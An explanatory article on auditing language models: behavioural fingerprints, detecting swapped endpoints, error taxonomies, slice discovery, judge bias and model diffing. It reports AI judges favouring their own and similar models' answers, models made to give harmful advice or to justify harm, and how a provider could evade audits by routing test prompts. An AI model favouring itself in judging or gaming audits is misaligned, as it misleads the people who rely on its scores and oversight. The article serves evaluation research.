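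An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for screening but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 services ran a different model from the one they advertised, the test would catch about 46 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950, so most of the flagged services would be running the model they advertised.

The error rate may also be higher in practice, because a provider trying to save money might substitute a close relative of the advertised model, whereas Bruckner's impostors came from the whole collection. The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, including some companies' flagships.

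A one-word habit does little to identify a model when many models share it. For example, many models favour the word "serendipity". In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time.

### Detecting changes in a live service

Most companies use a model through an *endpoint*, an internet address that accepts prompts and returns answers. The provider can change the model behind it without telling anyone. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe Stability Monitor, a system they built to detect such changes. Every few hours, it sends the endpoint 800 short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts, then converts the first token of each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token.

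For each prompt, the system compares the vectors from a baseline fingerprint with the new ones by calculating the *energy distance*:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two replies from the baseline, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the new fingerprint. If nothing has changed, a baseline reply is on average as far from a new reply as two baseline replies or two new replies are from each other, and $E$ is close to zero. The system adds up the distances for all the prompts.

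Chance alone produces some distance, so the system next runs a *permutation test*. It pools the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the total. It repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a total at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change.

A tester who checked a model every hour and raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 would get more than one false alarm a day on average. Stability Monitor instead adds up evidence from successive comparisons and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. After reporting a change, it uses the newest fingerprint as its baseline.

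Leshin and colleagues tested the system on their own endpoint. It detected four changes at the next hourly fingerprint: a different model family, a new version, different software for running the model, and a compressed copy. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, although five kinds of change are too few to establish a rate.

They also monitored Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot that several providers offer. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint never triggered an alarm, while nearly every new fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra did. In December the system flagged a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. This shows that the system can detect real changes, but an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model is different or worse.

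In earlier work, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the versions Meta released. Eleven gave significantly different answers, and some differed more than a different model would have. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model and found ten pairs whose answers differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. That cut-off is much smaller than the typical distance between different models, so Bruckner overstates the result in describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. At least one pair did exceed the typical distance. Cloudflare and Parasail gave very different answers when running the same small Llama model (0.72).

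Tests like these can miss a substituted model or flag an honest one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' method to small models that a provider might compress to save money. The method usually detected the compressed copy in only about 5% of trials, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between honest copies of the same model running on different software. A tester therefore needs to measure how much honest copies vary before treating a difference as evidence of substitution.

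### Profiles of a model's behaviour

A model's favourite numbers and first words are weak evidence of how it treats its users. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, by Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), uses "fingerprint" for something closer to a character profile. They gave 18 models 21 prompts that test reasoning, awareness of their own limits, neutrality, sycophancy and *robustness*, meaning whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers using written criteria.

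The large models mostly scored high on abstract reasoning and on tracing causes and effects, with many perfect scores. Their resistance to sycophancy varied much more, from 0.25 for Grok-4 to a perfect 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and a Llama model. Robustness ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. Pei and colleagues conclude that capabilities are converging, while sycophancy resistance and robustness depend on each developer's training choices.

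The prompts are too few to support this. The sycophancy score comes from two questions, one that assumes the Earth is flat and one that assumes the Eiffel Tower was built as a military watchtower. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points, so the difference between Grok-4 and Claude is three points on two answers. Robustness also depends on only two pairs of prompts. The convergence in reasoning may be partly a ceiling effect, since models of quite different ability can all get perfect scores on an easy test. Because the study compares models at only one point in time, it can't show whether they are becoming more alike.

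Using a single AI judge is another weakness, especially as Claude Opus 4.1 graded its own answers as well as the other models'. AI judges can favour certain kinds of answer, and with only one judge, such a preference looks like a trait of the models it grades. Claude may well have deserved its perfect score, because correcting someone who thinks the Earth is flat is easy. But there were only 36 sycophancy answers, so people could have graded them all and compared the results with Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the 18 models, led the design of the experiment and the analysis, under human guidance.

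The study also assigned each model a personality type based on the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, and 16 of the 18 fell into just two types. Even if those labels are accurate, they would hardly help to tell the models apart.

A profile of this kind covers traits that matter to users but measures them imprecisely, whereas Bruckner's method measures trivial habits precisely. To find out whether a model is sycophantic, a developer needs hundreds of varied prompts that test for it, several runs of each, and more than one judge.

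### From habits to errors

A successful fingerprint shows that a model has stable habits that the other models in the comparison don't share, but not that any of those habits is a mistake. Neither 42 nor 47 is a wrong answer to a request for a random number, and starting a response with "certainly" is harmless. OpenAI's goblins were also distinctive, but they were mostly an annoyance.

The reverse inference fails as well, because a serious fault can be too rare to help with identification. Suppose two models write identically, except that a fraction $r$ of one model's answers contain a feature that the other's never do. If a classifier sees one answer and each model is equally likely to have written it, the highest accuracy it can reach is

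$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{2}$$

If the feature is opening with "Certainly" and it appears in half of the answers, the limit on accuracy from one answer is 75%. If the feature is dangerous medical advice and it appears in one answer in 1,000, the limit is 50.05%. Collecting more answers helps, but there is still a 79% chance that 240 medical answers would contain none of the dangerous advice. Requests for random numbers and colours would never reveal it.

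Some slants are also hard to recognise even when they are always present. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) fingerprinted 25 open models under different settings by asking them for random sequences of two words or symbols. The method recognised models 86% of the time when they had standing instructions known to make them more harmful, but only 57% of the time when they were told to be conservative and 55% when told to be liberal. Earlier work had found that such political instructions shift a model's opinions considerably. A regulator looking for political slant would learn more by asking political questions.

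There is some direct evidence that style and error are linked, but the link was weak in Tieman and Markou's tests. Modarres and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped for rewriting and combining sources, which is another reason for caution. A model that regularly leaves an important qualification out of its summaries could be hard to identify from them and still mislead everyone who reads them.

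### Checking identity and tracing inheritance

Fingerprints are more useful for checking whether users are getting the model that was audited. If they aren't, the audit's findings may not apply. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's service but about 37% through the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence, not proof, of which model is behind an endpoint. But the medical scores alone show that an error rate measured on the official model would greatly understate the errors the resellers' customers see.

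A check has to detect the changes that matter for its purpose. LLMmap, an older fingerprinting method, is meant to recognise a model even after someone has modified it. Richardeau and colleagues found that when a model's safety refusals had been disabled, LLMmap generally still identified it as the original. That result is correct for a company tracing stolen models, but it would badly mislead a safety regulator.

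*FLIPS* instead treats each combination of model, standing instructions, temperature and compression as a separate target. With 32 queries, it picked the right one of 237 combinations 77% of the time. It was much worse at detecting new combinations. When a tenth of the combinations were new, it flagged 41% of the samples from them, and 77% of its flags were false alarms. In most cases it matched the new combination to a known one that differed in a single setting.

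An auditor who only needs to know whether the deployed model has changed can avoid this problem by comparing its answers directly with those recorded during the audit, as Stability Monitor does. The audit should then use the same standing instructions and settings as the product. A perfect match on everyday prompts wouldn't rule out a change in rare behaviour, so the auditor should also repeat some of the questions that revealed errors the first time. A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the audited model, which is a reason to vary them.

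Fingerprints can also show where a model's habits came from. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on example answers can therefore pass on a style or make two different models sound alike. These experiments didn't test whether mistakes spread in the same way, but a developer who trains on another model's answers has good reason to check for that model's known errors.

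A close match between two finished models suggests a relationship but doesn't explain it. Bruckner found that the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers typically are to each other. One model could derive from the other, or both could have learned from similar data. An earlier Palmyra model's wrong answers almost exactly matched those of Google's text-unicorn.

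Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one. In Bruckner's data, an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, apparently because later training had changed its outputs. Modarres and colleagues compared three small models with the larger ones they were derived from, and a classifier could tell each pair apart between 75% and nearly 100% of the time. A new model's outputs may therefore look nothing like its parent's even if it has inherited some of the parent's errors, and only testing for those errors can reveal them.

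## Sorting a model's failures into types

To describe a model's weakness, a tester has to group its failures, because a list of individual errors doesn't predict how the model will do on questions outside the test. According to *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a single error often belongs to a wider pattern.

Testers can sort a model's failures by topic, by features of the input or by cause. Suppose a model miscalculates the tax on the sale of a house. The topic is tax law. A relevant feature might be that the question is long or gives prices in two currencies. The cause might be bad arithmetic, an overlooked exemption or a misreading of the question. A tester can identify the topic and features from the question alone, but has to read the model's answer to find the cause. The cause matters for repairs, since more training on tax law won't fix arithmetic errors.

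### Grouping failures by cause

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe ErrorMap, a four-step method that uses language models to sort failures by cause.

1. **Analyse each failure.** An analyst model receives the question, the failed answer, the reference answer if there is one, and right answers that other models gave. It lists what a right answer needs, such as a formula or a fact, and checks the failed answer against each requirement, quoting its evidence. It then gives the first major mistake a short label, such as "Causal Misinterpretation". ErrorMap uses the first mistake because later steps are likely to go wrong as a result.
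2. **Form categories.** A model reads a batch of up to 500 labels, with the frequency of each, and proposes no more than 25 categories with definitions. It revises them as it reads further batches, then checks the final list for overlaps.
3. **Assign the failures.** A model puts each label into the category that fits best. This step relies on the label alone, so a vague label can land in the wrong category even if the analysis behind it was good.
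4. **Subdivide.** The same process can run again within each category, to a depth of three levels.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this method to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 failures, and sorted them into 17 categories, which they call ErrorAtlas. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question asked for and by computation mistakes. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, so a benchmark's subject doesn't reliably show why a model fails it.

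A tester finds what the paper calls a model's "failure signature" by counting how many of its failures fall into each category and comparing the result with other models' results on the same benchmark. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to logical errors than the other models, and Mixtral 8x22B was more prone to computation errors. The method can also compare two versions of a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on average and made far fewer computation and incomplete-reasoning errors. All these models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on which model is tested.

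The evidence that ErrorMap's labels are right is weaker than it looks. The categories covered 95.2% of the failures, but this only means that a category was available for them. To test accuracy, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues showed another model a failure with its assigned category and one other category chosen at random. The model preferred the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the alternative was random, the choice was rarely difficult. Even if ErrorMap constantly confused "logical reasoning error" with "incomplete reasoning", the two would appear together in only about one trial in 16.

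A better check of ErrorMap used failures that people had already sorted. The benchmark paper MMLU-Pro reports a manual review of GPT-4o's mistakes, which attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. But two sorters can reach the same percentages while disagreeing about many individual failures, so comparing the labels for each failure would be more convincing. The labels also describe only the first mistake visible in the written answer, which may not reflect what went wrong inside the model.

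### Counts and shares

An error profile can give the number of errors of each type or each type's share of a model's errors, and the two can rank models differently. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models 31 questions about the Saudi dialect of Arabic, mostly about expressions not meant literally. "May God whiten your face", for example, is a way to thank someone. Human scorers compared the answers with criteria that native speakers had written in advance, and sorted 466 errors into nine types. The table shows the five most common types, with each type's share of the model's errors in brackets.

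| Type of error | Gemini 3.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading or unclear framing | 54 (46%) | 39 (30%) | 37 (36%) | 44 (39%) |
| Omission | 22 (19%) | 21 (16%) | 24 (23%) | 17 (15%) |
| Irrelevant addition | 9 (8%) | 22 (17%) | 12 (12%) | 20 (18%) |
| Hallucination | 18 (15%) | 15 (11%) | 6 (6%) | 13 (11%) |
| Formatting | 2 (2%) | 14 (11%) | 17 (17%) | 14 (12%) |
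| All errors, including rarer types | 117 | 132 | 103 | 114 |

Claude made more framing errors than GPT-5.6, but these were a smaller share of its total because Claude made more errors overall. Users care about the counts, which determine how often they encounter each type of mistake. Dividing each count by the model's total removes the effect of its overall error rate and shows which mistakes are typical of that model.

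The shares of each error type add up to 100%, so a model that makes few errors of one type will have larger shares of the others. GPT-5.6 has the highest share of omissions, which Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues treat as part of its character, but it made only two more omissions than Gemini. If it had hallucinated as often as Gemini, the same 24 omissions would have been 21% of its errors. Its low number of hallucinations is a clearer difference. A tester should report counts and severity as well as shares. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but gave the worst single answer, which lost far more points for false or misleading content than it earned.

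These profiles are tentative. Each model answered each question only once, so the data can't separate systematic errors from random ones. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues don't report how often two scorers agreed, and scoring framing, the largest type, depends most on judgement. They also tested the questions on a model beforehand and revised or dropped any it answered perfectly. If that model was one of the four, its error count is probably too high.

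### Wrong signs in matrix calculations

Some types of failure are narrow enough to define exactly. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) gave ten models 660 problems about square matrices (grids of numbers) and didn't let them run code. They traced each of the 1,156 failures to its first wrong step. If the value at that step had the right size but the wrong sign, they called the failure a sign error. Four of the weaker models made 221 of the 270 sign errors, and Google's Gemini Pro made none.

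The same researchers studied these mistakes more closely in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026). One task was to calculate a determinant, a single number computed from a matrix. The usual method alternately adds and subtracts terms. In one case Qwen 2.5 wrote a minus before the third term instead of a plus, which turned −120 into +120. It did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and answered 323 instead of 83.

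Weak models made most of the sign errors, which is unsurprising because they fail more often in every way. The later paper provides a better comparison, with five open models each given hundreds or thousands of determinants from the same problem generator. The last column below is the number of sign errors divided by the number of problems.

| Model | Right answers | Sign errors as a share of failures | Sign errors per 100 problems |
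|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 54% | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 21% | 16% | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20% | 43% | 35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 11% | 20% | 18 |

Qwen and Mistral are about equally accurate, but Qwen makes sign errors nearly three times as often. Gemma makes the fewest sign errors per problem, but they account for over half of its failures, so its developer would gain a lot from fixing them. The models also differ in the direction of the mistake. Across determinants and a set of calculus problems, 88% of Phi's sign errors put a minus where a plus belonged, compared with 42% of Gemma's.

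A well-defined type of error doesn't necessarily have a cause of its own. Agarwal and colleagues found the internal signal that pushes a model towards writing a minus sign, and subtracted it as the model wrote. In Llama, this reversed some of the wrong signs but also spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs, because the same mechanism had produced both.

The mix of errors also changes with difficulty. In *LinAlg-Bench*, sign errors fell from 33% of failures on matrices with three rows to 17% on matrices with five. Cases where the model stopped calculating and invented an answer rose from 17% to 47%. Comparing two error profiles fairly therefore requires the same questions, or at least questions of the same difficulty.

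### Finding weak groups automatically

A tester who doesn't know what to look for can use *slice discovery*, which searches a test set for groups of items that a model fails unusually often. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by arranging the questions in a tree. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and software converts the descriptions into vectors. A clustering algorithm then divides the questions into groups with similar vectors, and keeps dividing until each group holds a single question. A language model writes a description of every group, starting with the smallest. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was right on 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but on only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

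EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a limit chosen by the user. It reports a group only if all its reasonably large subgroups are also below the limit. If a model is weak in algebra only because it's bad at abstract algebra, EvalTree reports abstract algebra instead of algebra as a whole. The reported groups can help improve the model. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on new problems aimed at its weak groups, its accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as when they trained it on general mathematics problems.

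However, a model can look weak on a group of questions because of how its answers are scored. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of questions about sensitive topics. Many of these questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

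A group can also look weak by chance. If a tester examines 41 unrelated groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{41} \approx 0.88$$

EvalTree doesn't correct for this, and Zeng and colleagues advise users to allow for it when setting the limit. When the researchers checked the groups on new questions, the models' accuracy in the weak groups generally stayed below the limit.

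Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) designed a stricter procedure, JANUS, in *Measurement Under Selection*. They tried it on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup, from project to code, and others needed three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model got 7.5% of the one-lookup questions wrong and 65% of the three-lookup questions, a difference, or *lift*, of 57.5 percentage points. In one case it answered with the vendor's identifier, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

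JANUS tests whether such a difference is more than chance in five steps.

1. Write down a list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as "needs a long chain", before looking at the errors. Divide the questions into two halves.
2. Calculate the lift of each property on the first half.
3. Create *decoys* by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. The groups stay the same size, but any remaining connection with the errors is accidental.
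4. Choose a threshold $\tau$ for the size of the lift. With $L$ properties and $K$ decoys, of which $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ respectively reach the threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

The analyst uses the lowest threshold at which this share is 10% or less. The analyst then recalculates the lift of the selected properties on the second half, and reports a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

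For example, suppose that 6 of 10 properties reach a threshold, and so do 4 of 200 decoys. About 2% of decoys pass by chance, so we would expect 0.2 of the 10 properties to pass by chance too. That is about 3% of the six that passed, which is low enough.

JANUS confirmed six properties in the experiment. Five involved the long chain, so they amount to one weakness. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none, although SliceLine, another slice-discovery tool, had reported groups with error rates of up to 93%. The second half of the data matters because an effect found in the first half can shrink. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one of the two benchmarks, a property that seemed to lower the error rate by 36 points in the first half lowered it by only 5 in the second.

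Even with these precautions, JANUS can confirm false patterns more often than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors on LongBench v2 so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check on the second half. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 3.7%.

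Small samples are a bigger problem. In simulations with 80 questions in each half, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 10 points only 3.3% of the time, and it reached an 80% success rate only when the difference was about 36 points. Other methods have this problem to some degree. Even a single planned comparison between error rates of 40% and 50% needs about 390 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no weak groups in a few hundred questions is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

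Long chains of lookups are probably harder for most models, so a tester who wants groups specific to one model can apply the same procedure to the residuals from an item response model. A group's description may also fit its members badly. *GH-ESD* (2025), which searches for errors in vision models, checks for this by testing whether the error rate rises as items match the description more closely.

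### AI judges favour similar models

Language models write the labels in ErrorMap and EvalTree, and in many tests an AI judge also decides which answers are wrong. This is the weakest part of the process, because a judge may make the same errors as the model it assesses.

Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark free-form answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without showing them the right answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own. The average correlation between these scores and similarity, measured by CAPA, the chance-adjusted agreement score, was 0.84. Part of this correlation is expected, since accurate models should score well and also tend to resemble strong judges. After controlling for accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for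 all nine.

In one example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of those from a Llama model ten times its size, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% versus 41%). This example may overstate the bias, because Qwen models did unusually well when they answered in their own words. Multiple-choice accuracy is therefore an imperfect control, and the effect of similarity could be somewhat smaller than the correlations suggest.

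Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes can distort scores even if the judge has no preference at all. They took the best model from each company on the Helm leaderboard and used its answers as the key for marking the others. A model then gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses one whenever it's right and the judge is wrong:

$$\text{inflation} = \Pr(\text{same wrong answer}) - \Pr(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

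Suppose the judge is 80% accurate and marks a model that is 60% accurate. If they give the same wrong answer to 9% of the questions, and the model is right on 5% where the judge is wrong, the model's score is 64%. Now suppose the judge marks a model that is 90% accurate. If they give the same wrong answer to 5% of the questions, and the model is right on 12% where the judge is wrong, the model's score is 83%. The real gap between the two models is 30 points, but the gap in their scores is 19. Kim and colleagues found that every judge inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

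Newer judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and on average each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of which model had written them explained the effect, so removing the models' names isn't enough to prevent it.

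These experiments concern scores, not labels for the causes of errors, but they have serious implications for an error profile. If the judge decides which answers are wrong, the profile will omit mistakes that come from false beliefs the judge shares with the model. ErrorMap's analyst model is less exposed to this problem because it works on answers already marked wrong and is usually shown a correct one. It could still identify the wrong step as the cause if it shares the misconception behind the failure.

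### Checking the judge

The most direct remedy is to use questions with known answers. *LinAlg-Bench* calculated every answer exactly with mathematical software and gave its judges a fixed rule for labeling any first mistake with the right size but the wrong sign as a sign error. For open-ended questions, a judge does better with a reference answer. Goel and colleagues gave five judges the right answers and took a majority vote. Comparison with that vote showed that judges without the right answers had accepted too many wrong ones.

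If a reference answer isn't available for every question, Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on questions where the truth is known. Suppose the judge accepts a share $t$ of the model's right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. A score of $s$ then implies a true accuracy of

$$a = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

If two models are both 60% accurate, a judge related to one of them might accept 95% of the right answers from either, but 30% of the wrong answers from the related model and 10% of those from the other. The related model would then score 69% and the other 61%. The formula recovers 60% for both only if the tester measures $f$ separately for each model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that earlier researchers similarly used tasks with checkable answers to separate unfair preference from cases where models in the judge's own family had given better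 answers.

People need to check the labels as well as the scores. *LinAlg-Bench* labelled 593 responses by hand, with extra weight on the largest matrices, where the judges were least reliable. The automatic labels matched the human ones in 92.6% of cases, but agreement on seven rare types of error fell below 70% for at least one size of matrix, so the paper left those types out of its analysis. A high overall figure can therefore hide poor labels for rare errors. It also takes many checks to assess a single type. If a person agrees with the judge on 18 of 20 failures, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

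A tester can also choose judges whose mistakes overlap little with the model's. Hossain and colleagues' results showed that choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee this, so the tester should measure each candidate's CAPA with the model on questions with known answers, and reject candidates that are too inaccurate to be useful. Two judges with different blind spots are better than one, because people can then concentrate on the cases where the judges disagree. People should also check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

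## Searching for differences nobody thought to test

A fixed test can measure only what its author thought of. OpenAI, for example, counted mentions of goblins only because a researcher had happened to notice a few. *Model diffing* compares a new model with its predecessor or a rival and looks for any difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens it to the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so that they don't have to reread all of it. Unlike a classifier that recognises a model by its outputs, a diffing method should describe the difference in words, so that a developer can decide whether it matters.

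The search can't find a fault that both models share, so what it can find depends on the choice of the second model. GPT-5.4 already mentioned goblins often, so GPT-5.5's habit would have looked smaller when compared with GPT-5.4 than with a model that never had the habit.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The simplest kind of diffing needs only the two models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with five steps.

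1. Send the same prompts to both models. They used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model read each pair of answers and list the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder, convert the descriptions into vectors and group similar ones. Because of the placeholder, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same group.
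4. Have a language model summarise each group as one hypothesis. The majority of the group decides which model the hypothesis describes. If less than 65% of the differences point to the same model, discard the group.
5. Test each hypothesis on new prompts (500 in this case). An AI judge sees both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, or neither.

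Two measures summarise the last step. *Frequency* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks an answer, and *accuracy* is the share of those picks that match the expected model. If the judge picks the expected model in 90 of 500 pairs, the other model in 10 and neither in 400, the frequency is 20% and the accuracy is 90%.

Earlier work had combined the two in a single score, equivalent to

$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

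Kempf and colleagues report how often a habit appears separately from how reliably it identifies the right model, because very different habits can get the same combined score. A habit that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The first could be a rare but serious fault, while the second is barely a difference. The researchers also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, and recorded how many hypotheses the judge accepted on the original 1,000 prompts.

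They used these measures to compare the method with one based on a sparse autoencoder. A language model computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, for each token of text it processes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. Each entry, or *feature*, ideally responds to something recognisable, such as table formatting or a threatening tone. A third model with a sparse autoencoder processed both models' answers, and software searched for features that were active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's. This method also needs no access to the internals of the two models being compared.

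The two methods were about equally good on accuracy, frequency and interest. The first gave more abstract descriptions, and the judge usually accepted more of its descriptions. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables, but the sparse autoencoder described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Kempf and colleagues knew of no earlier documentation of these changes.

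The methods also found a rare fault that researchers had planted by training a small Qwen model on risky financial advice. The training made the model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The hypothesis that it gave unethical or dangerous advice applied to only 3.4% of the new pairs, about 17, but the judge picked the right model every time. Only the first method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

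Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Few of the WildChat prompts gave the model an opportunity to show this assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. Both methods instead detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

A hypothesis that applies to only a few answers can still reach a high accuracy by luck. Guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore added a significance test. They grouped prompts by topic and had a language model propose one difference per group after reading 20 pairs of answers. A second language model read the proposal and one answer to a new prompt, and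 scored which of the two models being compared the answer fitted better. A proposal passed if the scores separated the two models' answers better than chance would, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction meant to keep false findings to 5% of those reported.

As a check on the method, one copy of a Gemini model received hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The method recovered the persona in every run, even from prompts about other personas' topics, where about 65% of the prompt groups yielded a description that matched the persona.

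Pope and colleagues then looked for side effects of real changes. One change edited ten facts in a small Llama model by directly altering its internal numbers. The edited model repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, probably because the edits included facts about places such as Tirana, the capital of Albania. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test with yes-or-no questions had detected almost no change.

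The results depend heavily on the prompts. Another of the models had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On statements about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. On prompts that asked the model to complete texts about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, because the model now left more blanks and got more facts wrong. Pope and colleagues see the first result as evidence that their method doesn't invent differences. That result is encouraging, but nobody knows how many real differences there were to find, so comparing two identical models would be a clearer test.

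Each hypothesis cost about $0.09 to produce and test, or roughly $12 for all 135. A hypothesis can pass without being true in every detail, because it often combines several differences and only has to help the second model tell the answers apart.

### Comparing the models' internal features

Another approach compares the two models' activations directly using a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. A feature can then represent the same concept in both. An ordinary crosscoder is poor at finding concepts that only one model has, because training favours features that help rebuild both models' activations.

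Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the paper behind Anthropic's tool, solve this by dividing the dictionary into three parts: shared features $I_S$, features reserved for model A ($I_A$) and features reserved for model B ($I_B$). The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from the shared features and that model's own:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_S \cup I_A} f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_S \cup I_B} f_i\, d_i^B$$

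Here $f_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the vectors that represent it in models A and B. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features. 5% of them (about 6,550) belonged only to model A, and another 5% belonged only to model B.

The activations from the two models also have to come from the same point in the same text, but the models may split that text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's software extends the shorter piece until both cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the end of each piece.

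After training, Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature from the texts that activated it most. The researchers selected features whose descriptions suggested a worrying difference in behaviour and tested them by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model is writing and watching how its answers change. The first two features in the table come from a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, and the third from a comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model.

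| Feature | Model | When strengthened | When weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Makes strongly pro-government statements | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
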